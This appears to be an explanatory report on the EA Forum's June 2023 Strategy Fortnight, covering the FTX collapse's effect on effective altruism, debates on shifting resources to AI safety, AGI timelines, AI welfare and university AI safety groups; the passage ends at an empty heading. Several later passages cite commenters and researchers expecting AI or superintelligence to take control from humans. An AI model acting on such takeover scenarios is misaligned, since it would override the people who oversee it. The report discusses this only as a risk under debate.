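# EA Strategy Fortnight, June 2023: effective altruists debate AI safety and their own future after FTX

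## The FTX collapse and how the event worked

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most, and the movement of people who pursue it. They donate money or choose careers with that aim, and they work on problems as different as malaria, factory farming and the risks of advanced AI. The movement has no governing body, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) comes closest. It runs the EA Global conferences, supports local groups and operates the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. From 12 to 24 June 2023, the Forum hosted EA Strategy Fortnight, a push for public posts about where the movement should go. Seven months earlier, EA had lost one of its largest funders when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in what turned out to be a criminal fraud.

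### What EA lost

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX with Gary Wang in 2019. He also co-founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and spoke publicly about EA and "earning to give", which means taking a high-paying job to donate the income. The EA Forum's *FTX collapse* page describes the FTX Foundation as a major source of money for EA projects. The foundation's Future Fund made grants for work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety.

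In early November 2022 it emerged that Alameda held much of its wealth in FTT, a token that FTX had issued. FTX had less than $1 billion in liquid assets against $9 billion in liabilities, and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff announced their resignation the same day. Projects that had counted on its grants lost them, and some people who had already received FTX money feared that the bankruptcy estate would demand it back.

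Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the sentencing judge's figures in Neumeister (2026), *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. On appeal, he argued that the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would be repaid in time. A federal appeals court rejected this argument on 12 June 2026. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the court reasoned that prosecutors did not need to prove he meant anyone to lose money, because he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their deposits to Alameda, even if he firmly believed he could return them.

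The ruling relates to a worry that many people in EA voiced in 2022. Some critics thought that Bankman-Fried's utilitarian philosophy and his habit of judging gambles by their average payoff had encouraged the fraud, or at least helped him excuse it. Others accused EA's leaders of ignoring early warnings about him. The criminal case does not settle either accusation. In September 2026 he asked the US Supreme Court to review his conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, as Law360 reported in *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, and the petition appears to be still pending. He has also applied for a presidential pardon, which President Trump has said publicly he will not grant. According to Bitcoin Magazine, Bankman-Fried cannot leave prison before 2044.

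### How badly the collapse hurt EA's reputation

In one of the fortnight's posts, *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), Ben West and Emma Richter tried to measure the damage by pulling together surveys of people in EA, university students and the American public. West organised the event and was then CEA's interim managing director.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, ran the survey of insiders in December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy. It found that satisfaction with EA had dropped by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. Around half of the respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organisations, their leaders, or the community and its norms. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leadership. But 47% thought the community had responded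 well so far, while 21% disagreed.

Outsiders had mostly not connected EA with FTX. In a campus survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023, 13 of the 233 students who had come across EA (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what effective altruism meant or where they had heard of it. In May 2023 CEA asked organisers of university EA groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect from it. Rethink Priorities also polled the US public before and after the collapse. About 99% of the people who knew of EA did not mention FTX, and attitudes among those who knew of EA stayed positive or improved slightly. The few who knew of both EA and FTX had a much lower opinion of EA, by 1.5 standard deviations, though the margin of error was wide.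 West and Richter give no sample size for these polls or for the survey of organisers.

Finally, fundraisers reported anecdotally that a couple of large donors had grown more cautious about funding EA community building, a few others were giving more to fill the gap, and most had not changed. From all the evidence, West and Richter concluded that the crash "hasn't, overall, impacted sentiments toward EA very much", but added that it had affected people in other ways, including their mental health and trust in leaders.

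Several readers drew the opposite conclusion from the figures for insiders. One said such satisfaction scores usually fall between 7 and 9.5, because anyone who would answer 3 has already left and doesn't fill in members' surveys. A drop of up to a point therefore covers a good part of that range. A commenter analysed the individual responses of the 951 people who gave ratings for both before and after the collapse. Satisfaction fell for 43%, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Two-thirds of those whose satisfaction fell dropped by a single point.

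The same commenter used this to calculate the probability of superiority, which estimates the share of people who would pick "before" if they had to say when they were more satisfied. The commenter added the share whose rating fell to half the share whose rating did not change: 42.7% + (0.5 × 53.2%) = 69.3%. A result of 50% would mean no overall shift, and 69.3% corresponds to roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with "not very much". West and Richter's post also omits the December survey's finding that 38% of respondents were less likely to associate with EA because of the crisis.

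The student figure also has a weakness because, as another reader objected, asking people where they first heard of EA misses those who heard of it years ago and have since come to think less of it. Asking people directly about their concerns would have been more informative.

In October 2023 an anonymous Forum user compiled data on what people had done. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to effective charities, was receiving about 70% fewer new pledges a month than in 2022. The number of donors to EA Funds, a donation platform, had grown year on year in every month from its opening in 2017 until December 2022, when the growth ended. By September 2023 the number of monthly donors was about 20% lower than a year earlier. The EA Newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 150 a month after it. The number of people logging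 in to the Forum each month more than doubled in the year to October 2022, but in August 2023 it was level with a year earlier. Visits to the main introductory page on EA's website were at their lowest since 2017.

These numbers show a broad decline but are much weaker evidence of its cause. The Future Fund's money disappeared just as EA's reputation suffered, and either loss could have slowed recruitment. 2022 was also an unusually high baseline, because publicity around William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had drawn in readers that summer. Traffic to the introductory page had begun to fall in February 2022, before anyone suspected FTX. A staff member of 80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation, replied that its own measures had dipped in early 2023 but looked healthier overall, which to her suggested a return to normal growth. The analyst made the stronger case on this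 narrower point, answering that rapid growth usually tapers off, whereas here it had stopped abruptly, in the month of the bankruptcy, across several unrelated series.

The two accounts are compatible. Most of the surveys behind West and Richter's reading polled people outside EA, who could hardly think worse of a movement they had never heard of. Pledges, donations and newsletter subscriptions come from people already in EA or close to joining, the same population in which the December survey found falling satisfaction and trust. The opinion data also end in spring 2023 at the latest, and the December survey predates press reports that EA leaders had been warned about Bankman-Fried, while the data on pledges, donations and subscriptions continue to September. So the broad public barely reacted, while the people EA drew its donors and recruits from pulled back, for reasons that nobody has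 properly separated.

### The invitations

The fortnight was partly a response to lost trust in leaders. After the bankruptcy, many prominent people in EA stopped speaking in public, often citing legal advice. Seven months later, some members were still waiting for an account of what had gone wrong and what would change. When one of them complained about this under the survey post, West agreed that some people had been slow to communicate and said this was part of his reason for organising the event.

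West's announcement of 7 June, *EA Strategy Fortnight (June 12-24)* (2023), described the problem more generally as a lack of public discussion about EA strategy, especially from people in leadership positions. He presented the fortnight as an experiment in whether a simple "event" could get people to publish more. He wrote to people who had shown him unpublished strategy documents, to heads of EA organisations and to others suggested by acquaintances. About half agreed. He had approached some people because he disagreed with them.

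The announcement lists 28 pledged entries, several from readers who volunteered in the comments. West warned that the list was a convenience sample, skewed strongly towards people who can write a Forum post with little effort, so the posts should not be treated as a survey of what EA's leaders thought. West also asked readers not to take any post as an official consensus statement. The posts were not binding on anyone, including the participants' employers.

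The event offered no prizes. EA had recently held a contest for criticism of the movement, and some outsiders had dismissed it as a way of paying for the criticism that leaders wanted to hear. One commenter thought the new format might work better because heads of organisations, who had never needed a contest to be heard, had accepted personal invitations to take part.

Another commenter was put off because he had drafts of his own and expected a flurry of posts by higher-status people to overshadow them. West replied that people drawn to the Forum by a popular topic go on to read other things, so an unknown author was probably slightly better off posting during a busy week. A third participant proposed reserving a few days for lesser-known writers. West invited him to organise that himself, but he decided it was too late to ask people who had already pledged posts to hold off.

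### The posts and their scores

As of 19 April 2026, the EA Forum's *EA Strategy Fortnight* (2023) page listed 40 posts, including West's announcement and retrospective. About three-quarters of the pledged posts are among them, some under new titles. Three posts, including MacAskill's on decision-making in EA, came out on 26 June, two days after the event officially ended. The table groups all 40 posts into rough themes based on their titles and gives their karma (the weighted sum of readers' votes) as of 19 April 2026.

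| Theme | Posts | Highest karma | Median karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding and giving | 4 | 386 | 198 |
| Culture, trust and communication | 10 | 183 | 115 |
| Particular causes and projects | 4 | 400 | 106 |
| How EA organisations work and make decisions | 9 | 271 | 95 |
| Community building, local groups and field building | 9 | 233 | 64 |
| The event itself | 4 | 142 | 51 |

Five posts scored above 200. They covered progress for farmed animals (400), the role of ordinary donors in easing EA's funding shortage (386), MacAskill's question of who makes decisions in EA (271), West's post on the movement's possible "third wave" (233), and the flow of money into movement building (206). Most were not mainly about AI. AI appears in only five of the 40 titles, and the highest-scoring of those posts, Jeff Sebo's on principles for AI welfare research, reached 144. The posts on whether student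 groups should form around AI safety or EA scored 80 or less.

The Forum readers' favourite post was a note of thanks, which shows what they wanted to hear in June 2023. Karma is a poor guide to importance, though, because readers vote for what they enjoy or agree with, and an encouraging post has an advantage in a bad year.

Stencel (2023), in *EA's success no one cares about*, argued that critics inside and outside EA had taken its achievements for granted, most clearly its work for farmed animals. Stencel, a co-founder of the animal advocacy group Anima International, wrote that the animal movement had plenty of devoted activists before EA but almost no money. He cited an estimate by Lewis Bollard, who built up Open Philanthropy's animal welfare programme, that the world was spending about $20 million a year on farmed animal welfare when Open Philanthropy entered the field. Open Philanthropy,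 then the largest funder of EA community building, had since given more than $200 million. In 2012 Stencel's colleagues had worried about paying for petrol to reach the farms they were investigating. Five years later, activists from around the world met in Warsaw to coordinate campaigns against companies.

Stencel thinks money was only part of what Open Philanthropy contributed. It also paid for training and fundraising capacity, whereas most funders want quick results from a single campaign. It pushed groups to adopt policies against harassment, and it favoured organisations that did not attack each other. Stencel, who had burned out in 2012 after an international meeting full of such attacks, valued this last preference most. He also credits EA with bringing in charity evaluators and extending concern to shrimp and insects, though he thinks some of the evaluators' early studies of leafleting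 misled the movement. He cites the decline of cage farming as a result of the work. Polish retailers ignored his group's demands in 2014, and the first of them made commitments in 2016.

Stencel says that the post is subjective and that Open Philanthropy is his organisation's main funder. The harder problem is knowing what would have happened otherwise. He guesses that at least 70% of his group's work would not exist at its present scale without EA, but he offers no comparison, and one reader asked whether any rich donor who hired Bollard would have got the same results without an EA movement. Stencel conceded that funding was most likely the biggest factor. Bollard agreed that the money accounted for the vast majority of the impact, though he doubted that it would have been so effective without EA's ideas and community. The post makes a good case that a funder steeped in EA changed animal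 advocacy, but a weaker one for the conferences, local groups and online discussion that most of the fortnight was about.

### West's verdict and the AI pause debate

In a retrospective on 29 June, West judged the experiment a clear success on its own terms, because a modest amount of asking had produced a good many posts. He thought the event had mostly added to activity on the Forum rather than just drawing readers away from other posts, though he admitted this was hard to know. Some of the scores disappointed him. He would have liked more engagement with Sebo's post and with Arden Koehler's post on whether to move resources from EA in general to particular fields. Koehler's post had 138 karma in the April count.

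West also noticed that less visible writers joined because they expected the event to bring them more attention, while well-known writers joined because they expected it to bring them less. A prominent person who publishes alone on a contentious subject attracts much of that week's attention, so publishing the same essay among two dozen other posts feels less risky. West thought people in EA underestimated how much prominent people experience visibility as a burden.

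The scores only partly support the fear of crowding. One reader of the retrospective pointed out that well-connected people wrote most of the top posts, and the two posts with negative scores came from authors who were not on West's list. But a post about how EA communicates on disability, also from outside the list, scored 134, close to Koehler's.

West ended with ideas for further events that he hoped someone would organise. One was a debate week on whether there should be a moratorium on AI, with recruited authors writing at length. He ran a very similar event himself in September 2023, and the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page collects the posts. An open letter that March, with about 30,000 signatories, had prompted the debate by calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of AI systems. Authors had chosen their own subjects during the fortnight, but for the debate West set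 one question and recruited 11 people who disagreed about it, including a campaigner for a pause and an anonymous researcher at a major AI company. The series opened on 16 September with three posts, on what a pause would involve, what risks it would carry and what a concrete policy might look like. The rest were to follow at one a day. The blogger Scott Alexander published a summary in October. He found that nearly everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but that they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible and whether it would make things better.

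## Should EA put its resources into AI safety?

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what a movement with several causes should do about it. EA could keep recruiting people to its general ideas and let them choose a problem to work on, or it could spend more of its money and staff time on building up AI safety directly. *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (Koehler, 2023) gave the fortnight's fullest account of this choice. Arden Koehler, who worked at 80,000 Hours, had written the first version as an informal memo some months earlier.

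Principles-first community building means recruiting and supporting people around EA's general ideas rather than one cause. An example is a discussion group that compares malaria, factory farming and AI before anyone picks a career. Koehler calls this building "EA per se" and says such a community backs any cause only tentatively, for as long as it believes that doing so does the most good. Field building means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on one problem, as in a fellowship that trains programmers to do AI safety research. An introductory AI safety course within EA's online programmes, of the kind Chris Leong suggested in a comment on Koehler's post, would be both.

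### Koehler's case for a modest shift

Koehler lists seven reasons people might have for moving resources from general EA to particular fields, and gives a quick verdict on each.

| Reason for the shift | Koehler's verdict | Her grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FTX damaged EA's brand | Some reason, but not a strong one | The public seems to think less badly of EA than insiders fear |
| General EA attracts or empowers people like Bankman-Fried | Fairly weak | High stakes and big ambitions probably attract them, and a field devoted to preventing pandemics has both |
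| EA has too many stakeholders | Mostly weak | Any field that matters will acquire stakeholders too |
| People are more confident that some problems matter far more than others | Strong, if the confidence is justified | Searching for new causes is then worth less |
| Fields have become easier to build | Strong | AI safety is going mainstream, and people in EA have gained expertise |
| The EA label covers too many different things | Not strong | Comparing causes is part of EA's appeal |
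| General EA is going badly anyway | False | It has attracted talented people and made progress on important problems |

The fourth reason includes short AI timelines, meaning estimates that AI will transform the world soon. General community building takes years to produce results, so it looks worse the less time there is. Koehler accepts this but notes that it is mainly a reason to invest in AI safety and gives little support to building separate fields for farmed animals or global health.

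The complaint about the label came from senior people, including Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. He had written that EA puts very different projects under a label that seems self-righteous and "punchable". A colleague of Koehler's feared that bad publicity in one area would hurt the others. Koehler replies that ranking causes is bound to annoy people but is also what makes EA interesting, though she admits she may be generalising from what attracted her. She suspects that some of her peers were simply less willing to face criticism after FTX.

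Koehler also gives reasons to keep funding general EA. People find it hard to question whether a whole field is a good idea when everyone around them works in it. A shared community makes it easier to change fields and draws attention to questions that fall between them, such as how AI affects nuclear risk. Strange new problems would probably get less attention without it. Many people in EA also try to stay "up for grabs", meaning they are willing to move to whichever problems are most pressing. If EA split into separate fields, the initial division of people and money would be much harder to correct. Koehler's tentative best guess is that EA should shift modestly towards particular fields.

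Koehler suspects that the disagreement is really about the fourth reason, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a person working on the most important problem does 10 units of good, and a person working on any other problem does 1. Suppose also that a sum of money can produce either ten AI safety workers through field building, or six people through general EA who will all go to whichever problem proves most important. If *p* is the probability that AI safety is that problem, the ten AI safety workers do 10 × (10*p* + 1 − *p*) = 10 + 90*p* units of good on average. The six generalists do 60. Field building is therefore better when *p* is above 56%. It does 91 units of good if *p* is 90%, but only 37 if *p* is 30%. The weaker reasons matter less. If a damaged brand cut the six recruits to five, the threshold would only fall to 44%. Koehler does not say how confident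 people should be about AI, so her post does not settle which option is better.

The ranking of causes can also change over time. One commenter expected global health to remain a pressing cause almost permanently, while progress might make farmed animals, pandemics and possibly AI less urgent. Another replied that an economy growing 4% a year, roughly Africa's recent rate, becomes 50 times larger in a century. Someone in the equivalent position to a person now living on $1.50 a day would then have $75 a day. If even global health could become less pressing, there is some value in a community that can move between causes, provided there is time for the ranking to change.

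The commenter jackva thought Koehler's point about critical thinking was the key one, because an organisation with a single cause employs people who share its beliefs and can hardly tell its donors that its problem has become less important. When asked where this was already happening, jackva declined to discuss particular organisations and described the benefits of working on a research team that covers several causes and compares climate work with work on other risks. The incentive is plausible, but jackva gives no example of an organisation it misled.

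Jaime Sevilla saw the opposite danger, that people can easily argue over EA as an abstract idea and fool themselves into thinking they are doing good. He wrote that concrete work builds expertise and gives quick feedback. His argument favours field building most where results are visible, such as whether a retailer stops selling eggs from caged hens. AI safety researchers can learn quickly whether an experiment worked, but they can't observe whether they have made a catastrophe less likely, so they still run some risk of the self-deception Sevilla describes.

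### How much time is left

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, added an argument about timing in a comment on Koehler's post on 7 July 2023. He wrote that if transformative AI is less than ten years away, a movement devoted to AI safety looks more compelling, but if it is more than 30 years away, general EA looks better. Over those decades the best cause could change, a wider range of skills would be useful, and EA would have time to compound as recruits bring in further recruits. A movement with 10% net growth a year would become 2.6 times as large in ten years and 17 times as large in 30. AI safety groups can compound too, and MacAskill said he had begun to work out the comparison but had run out of time.

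MacAskill thought long timelines deserved weight. At the time, a public forecasting site gave a 10% chance that even "weakly general" AI would arrive only after 2050, and about a 20% chance that superintelligence would arrive more than 30 years after weakly general AI. He therefore suggested preparing for both short and fairly long timelines and focusing less on those in between. Some people could work on AI for ten years and then reconsider, while others built general EA.

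MacAskill estimated that an 18-year-old student would usually need at least five years to contribute meaningfully to AI safety. If an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was most likely in the next ten years, half of that window would have passed before the student could help. He took this as a point in favour of general EA on campus. Leong objected that a student can organise a petition or a protest much sooner. MacAskill still agreed that EA should move significant resources to AI, and said he didn't know whether it would move too few or too many.

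Ben West questioned whether long timelines make adaptability more valuable. He expected the world to change faster if AI arrived soon, which would make people who can switch to new work more useful. In his deliberately exaggerated example, humanity's values become fixed just one year after the first language model with feelings. EA could persuade people to drop their work and study digital minds in that year. With 100 years, an ordinary academic field would develop without EA's help. West granted that short timelines also call for more work on AI safety, but thought that on balance they might still make EA more useful.

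West's example relies on adaptable people who already have skills, while MacAskill's argument about compounding and his calculation about students concern people EA has not yet recruited. Short timelines can therefore make the existing EA community more valuable and recruitment less valuable.

MacAskill has since moved closer to this view. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he argued that improving how EA thinks and uses its resources had become more urgent than growing it, partly because growth takes years to produce results. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert. He also updated the student calculation. A typical member of a university EA group is about 20 and needs three years to start contributing to AI safety, so they would start in 2028 at the earliest. That would leave a few years of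 useful work if AGI arrived when MacAskill expected, and almost none if it came sooner.

Forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner than they did in 2023. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, the site MacAskill had cited, expected weakly general AI in September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. They expected superintelligence 28 months after that, with a range of 8 to 117 months. Adding the two central estimates gives a date around the start of 2030. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect faster progress. They think a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

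An 18-year-old who starts training in December 2026 and needs five years would be ready at the end of 2031, and a 20-year-old who needs three would be ready at the end of 2029. On these forecasts, neither training new students for technical AI safety nor slowly growing general EA has much time to produce results. The stronger options are to redirect people who already have relevant skills and to do political work that needs less training. There is still some case for recruitment if AI progress slows or governments slow it down. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people remain sceptical of the new forecasts.

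### West's third wave

A week before Koehler's post, West had written about a possible third wave of EA, dividing the movement's past into two periods. From 2010 to 2017 it mainly lacked money and mostly asked people for donations, and its flagship cause was global health. From 2017 to 2023 it mainly lacked talent, so it asked students and young professionals to change careers, and its flagship became longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. West called the model highly simplified. It leaves out animal welfare, the cause through which he had joined EA.

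West saw two signs that a third wave of EA had begun in 2023. EA had much less money than in mid-2022, after FTX collapsed and Meta's share price and the wider markets fell, and AI safety had become relatively mainstream. If he had to choose a starting date, it would be 22 March 2023, when the open letter calling for a pause in AI training appeared. One commenter dated the change to November 2022 instead and thought West had overlooked the loss of trust and optimism after FTX. Another pointed out that markets had recovered, and guessed that EA had more committed funding than during most of the second wave.

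For the third wave, West sketched three futures to show how much they could vary, without calling any of them likely:

- EA turns to politics. The public wants strict regulation of AI, the technical problems prove fairly easy, and a typical EA project is a grassroots petition for a moratorium.
- AI safety leaves EA to become a field of its own, and those who stay take up problems that still sound strange, such as digital sentience.
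- AI safety and its advocates leave, and EA returns to donations and non-AI causes, with animal welfare as its flagship.

Jeff Sebo's *Principles for AI Welfare Research* (2023) proposed AI welfare as one of the strange problems. It asked whether AI systems could have experiences that are good or bad for them, and how people should treat them if so. Sebo applied EA's standard test of scale, neglect and tractability. There could eventually be far more digital minds than biological ones, so even if each had only a small chance of having a little welfare, the expected total could be large. Few people were working on the question. It was unclear whether research could make progress, but Sebo thought the best way to find out was to try.

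Much of the post draws lessons from research on animals. Sebo recommends asking which capacities a particular system has, and to what degree, instead of whether "AI" is conscious. He wants researchers to express their conclusions as probabilities, because nobody can observe another mind directly. He also warns against both seeing human traits that are absent and denying ones that are present. He thinks the framing should be right from the start, because research fields tend to keep the form they take early on.

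One commenter compared the computing power that might be available in 2033 with a rough figure for the human brain, and estimated that this much computing power could run the equivalent of 100 million human minds at once. The stated inputs give about 35 million, but this difference is small next to the commenter's margin of error, a factor of a thousand in either direction. The estimate depends much more on the assumption that AI would get as much consciousness from a given amount of computation as a brain does. Sebo's post supports Koehler's point about neglected new problems, but it doesn't show that many people should work on AI welfare, because Sebo made no claim about how it ranks against other causes.

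Attention to AI welfare did grow. The EA Forum held a debate week on it in July 2024. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report published that November with Sebo among its lead authors, described growing recognition of the issue at AI companies, one of which was advertising for a scientist to study questions including machine consciousness. Sebo was running a research programme on the subject at New York University before the fortnight, so this growth is weak evidence for the influence of his post.

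In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), posted that September, Tom Barnes tentatively proposed a goal that resembled West's departure scenarios. He suggested that AI safety should grow among AI researchers while EA grew in other causes and as a movement in its own right. EA would then relate to AI safety as it already did to global health, a field that exists independently of EA.

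The replies suggested who might leave if the two stayed together. One commenter calculated that EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, while total development assistance for health was nearly $70 billion. People in that field therefore have plenty of other places to go, and some at EA conferences had said they were no longer sure they belonged. Another commenter feared that jobseekers would switch to AI for the funding rather than because the arguments had convinced them. This complicates Koehler's claim that people moved towards existential risks because they found the case persuasive. AI safety could also lose potential recruits if it stayed with EA. One person who came to EA Global in London hadn't known that the conference covered AI safety until someone suggested going.

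### The plan for a world with AGI

By October 2025, according to MacAskill, AI safety had its own momentum and institutions, which fits both of West's departure scenarios. Some people working on AI saw EA as a "legacy movement" that had served its purpose. Others wanted it to return to global health, animals and effective giving. MacAskill proposed that EA keep its existing causes but also help society through the arrival of AGI, working on problems that AI safety usually leaves out. His examples include AI welfare, the character that companies give their AI systems, AI-powered persuasion, the use of AI to seize political power, and the governance of space. He likened this proposal to West's scenario of stranger problems.

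MacAskill's rough figures for the change had at least 30% of EA's course material covering causes beyond the established ones, and about half of its online debate concerning the transition to AGI. About 15% of people in EA would work mainly on the newer causes at first, rising to 30% or more. He thought people joining those causes would generally do more good than additional technical safety researchers, who already had training programmes and could earn around $1 million a year at some companies.

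The proposal also changes the choice that Koehler described. MacAskill supports principles-first EA but worries that people use the phrase as cover for promoting the same old causes. He compares a principles-first movement to Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups in any industry. By his estimate, about 90% of its recent companies were in AI, because it expected the most revenue there. A principles-first movement can likewise concentrate on AI, as long as it would change focus again if the evidence changed.

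Toby Ord, another philosopher, offered a calculation in support. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that humanity wastes most of the future's value in some other way. The chance of a very good future is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Eliminating either danger raises it to 10%, while halving both raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. MacAskill replied that if the chance of the second failure is 50%, the expected value of the future starts at 5% of its potential. Ending the takeover risk would raise that to 50%, while halving both dangers would raise it to 41%. The case for splitting effort then depends on his further claim that halving two risks is probably easier than eliminating one.

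RobertM, another commenter, doubted that the second danger could be tackled separately. He expects superintelligence to take control from humans, for better or worse, so most of the newer causes would matter only if they affected which superintelligence gets built. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought some of the problems might be impossible to solve without a pause lasting decades. He added that a movement whose members had committed their careers to solving them sooner could make such a pause harder to achieve. MacAskill also favoured slowing down, but argued that extending the critical period from six months to a year would help at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. Wei Dai answered that a longer pause could be worth much more if several problems all had to be solved for the future to go well.

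Nick Laing objected to measuring EA by its new ideas. He noted that the charity evaluator GiveWell had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and warned against moving people out of fields where they had built up skills. MacAskill agreed that these were real achievements but replied that EA's question is how to do the most good, and that the answer would probably change as the world changed. Laing's examples show that the older causes were still doing well, but this falls short of West's scenario, in which EA returns to them and leaves AI behind.

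The political scenario looks less accurate in its details. West had imagined that campaigning would become the main work because the technical problems were easy. By November 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was calling for a pause because those problems were hard. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted developers to stop until alignment and security were in much better shape. West's sign of a money shortage is also outdated, because MacAskill expected people who had grown rich from the rising value of AI companies to donate billions of dollars more.

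The new causes lacked people and institutions more than money. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, commented on MacAskill's essay that his team was open to funding more work in these areas than it received applications for. Another commenter doubted that most people should try them, because with so few mentors and so little feedback a newcomer could easily achieve nothing or do harm. MacAskill acknowledged that these fields could not yet absorb many people. He expected a few people to build them up while most pursued other careers and prepared to switch later, as with AI safety in about 2014. AI safety then took roughly a decade to become an established field, far longer than the new causes would have under the forecasts of late 2026.

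## AI safety groups or EA groups: the university evidence and what organisations chose

Universities offered the closest thing to a test of Koehler's question, because by 2023 several had both an EA group and an AI safety group, which focused on risks from advanced AI. Late on 26 June, two posts for people running such groups appeared on the Forum within half an hour of each other. In one of them, *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023; "CB" is short for community building), Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who posts as kuhanj, argued for putting more resources into AI safety groups. He had run Stanford's EA group before helping to set up MIT's AI safety group, and had also helped with Harvard's. He assumes that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is probably the best way to do good, so he compares the two kinds of group only on how well they recruit people into AI safety.

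### Five times as many applications

At MIT, AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes over the previous year, with similar amounts of outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students who had done well in international science and mathematics competitions, or had significant research experience, took part in the AI safety programmes, compared with very few in the EA programmes. Jeyapragasan thought the pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly smaller ratios.

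His main explanation is that a programme about AI appeals to students who are good at AI. Its organisers also have to learn the subject, which prepares them for later research and makes the group more attractive to graduate students and professors. Many people who work full-time on AI risk, perhaps most, are not mainly motivated by concern for strangers or future generations, so a group doesn't need to persuade students of EA's ethics first. An AI safety group can also explain its spending more easily, because paid student organisers and rented offices look odd in a group that says it is about charity. Jeyapragasan expected AI safety groups to keep some of EA's habits, since members still have to compare technical research with policy and other ways of helping.

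The application figures are good evidence of what students at a few elite universities wanted in the year ChatGPT came out, but much weaker evidence of how many careers each group changed. Suppose 100 students apply to an AI safety programme and 20 to an EA programme. If 5% of the first group go into AI safety work that they would not otherwise have done, the EA programme would need a rate of 25% to match those five people. That is a high rate, but both rates exclude people who would have entered the field anyway. A competition winner who already follows AI might have found the field without a student club, whereas someone who came to EA to talk about malaria probably would not have.

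Jeyapragasan had similar doubts. The AI safety groups had not been active long enough to show lasting results, and he had few cases to judge from. Many of the people he expected to have the most impact had joined EA first and switched to AI later. He also thought strong ethical commitments might matter more over a whole career than excitement about the technology. In his experience, AI safety groups put less emphasis on careful reasoning, and organisers found it slightly unnatural to add.

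A commenter from Carnegie Mellon also reported a lot of interest in AI safety, and very little overlap between the people who came to AI safety events and EA events. If that is typical, AI safety and EA groups recruit different students, and the members of one would not join the other if their own group closed.

### The risk of training people to build more capable AI

Jeyapragasan also worried about students who learn about AI through a safety group and then take jobs making it more powerful. He thought earlier writing and recruitment on AI safety had significantly sped up AI development, possibly more than it had helped safety. But in his view, AI had since attracted so much attention that a few extra capabilities researchers would make little difference. He tentatively guessed that recruitment could be worthwhile even if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety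 researcher.

In the comments, readers debated the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers that university groups produced. One estimated it at about one to 20, reasoning that most members were already interested in AI, but did not trust the number. Another said they would be surprised if it were even as good as one to ten. Several knew people who had come through AI safety programmes, failed to find safety jobs or turned them down, and gone into capabilities work. Participants in one research training programme joked about having to do the same.

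Another comment put the ratio at 20 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, which briefly caused confusion. That figure described the whole field, and the commenter suggested that groups should at least not make it worse. Out of 21 recruits, the hopeful estimate gives 20 safety researchers, while a group that only matched the field would produce one. Nobody had data to settle this, and most of the effects would appear years after the students joined. One participant concluded that creating more safety organisations would matter more than persuading individual students, which makes sense if people join capabilities teams because safety jobs are scarce.

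Renan Araujo had met the same problem in low- and middle-income countries. His *Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC* (2023) drew on his work with Brazilian students and on conversations with dozens of organisers in such countries. He knew of people who were convinced by the arguments for AI safety, emigrated for fellowships, and ended up doing capabilities research at AI companies. The most talented might have found opportunities abroad anyway, so a local project might have added little for them.

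Araujo divides the preceding year into three phases. Until November 2022, funders readily paid for experiments, and organisers usually presented AI safety as part of EA or longtermism. After FTX collapsed, many projects stopped or slowed. Some never restarted when money returned, because their founders could not afford another period without a stable income. In Brazil, India and Mexico, professors and other experts warned newcomers that the field resembled a doomsday cult. From March 2023, AI risk suddenly became respectable, but organisers had to compete with many other groups for officials' attention, and an official could turn to someone else after one amateurish meeting.

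Araujo therefore advised people to begin by teaching a small group of colleagues, ask experienced researchers for criticism early, and approach policymakers only after building a track record. He admitted that people who waited might miss a moment when governments were willing to listen. His advice suits countries with almost no AI safety community, where the first group can shape how everyone else sees the field. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (2026), a map of the region's research, organising and government preparations, returns to the question from Brazil. Work in the region still relies heavily on foreign donors connected to EA, so the instability that Araujo described could return.

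### The case for keeping both

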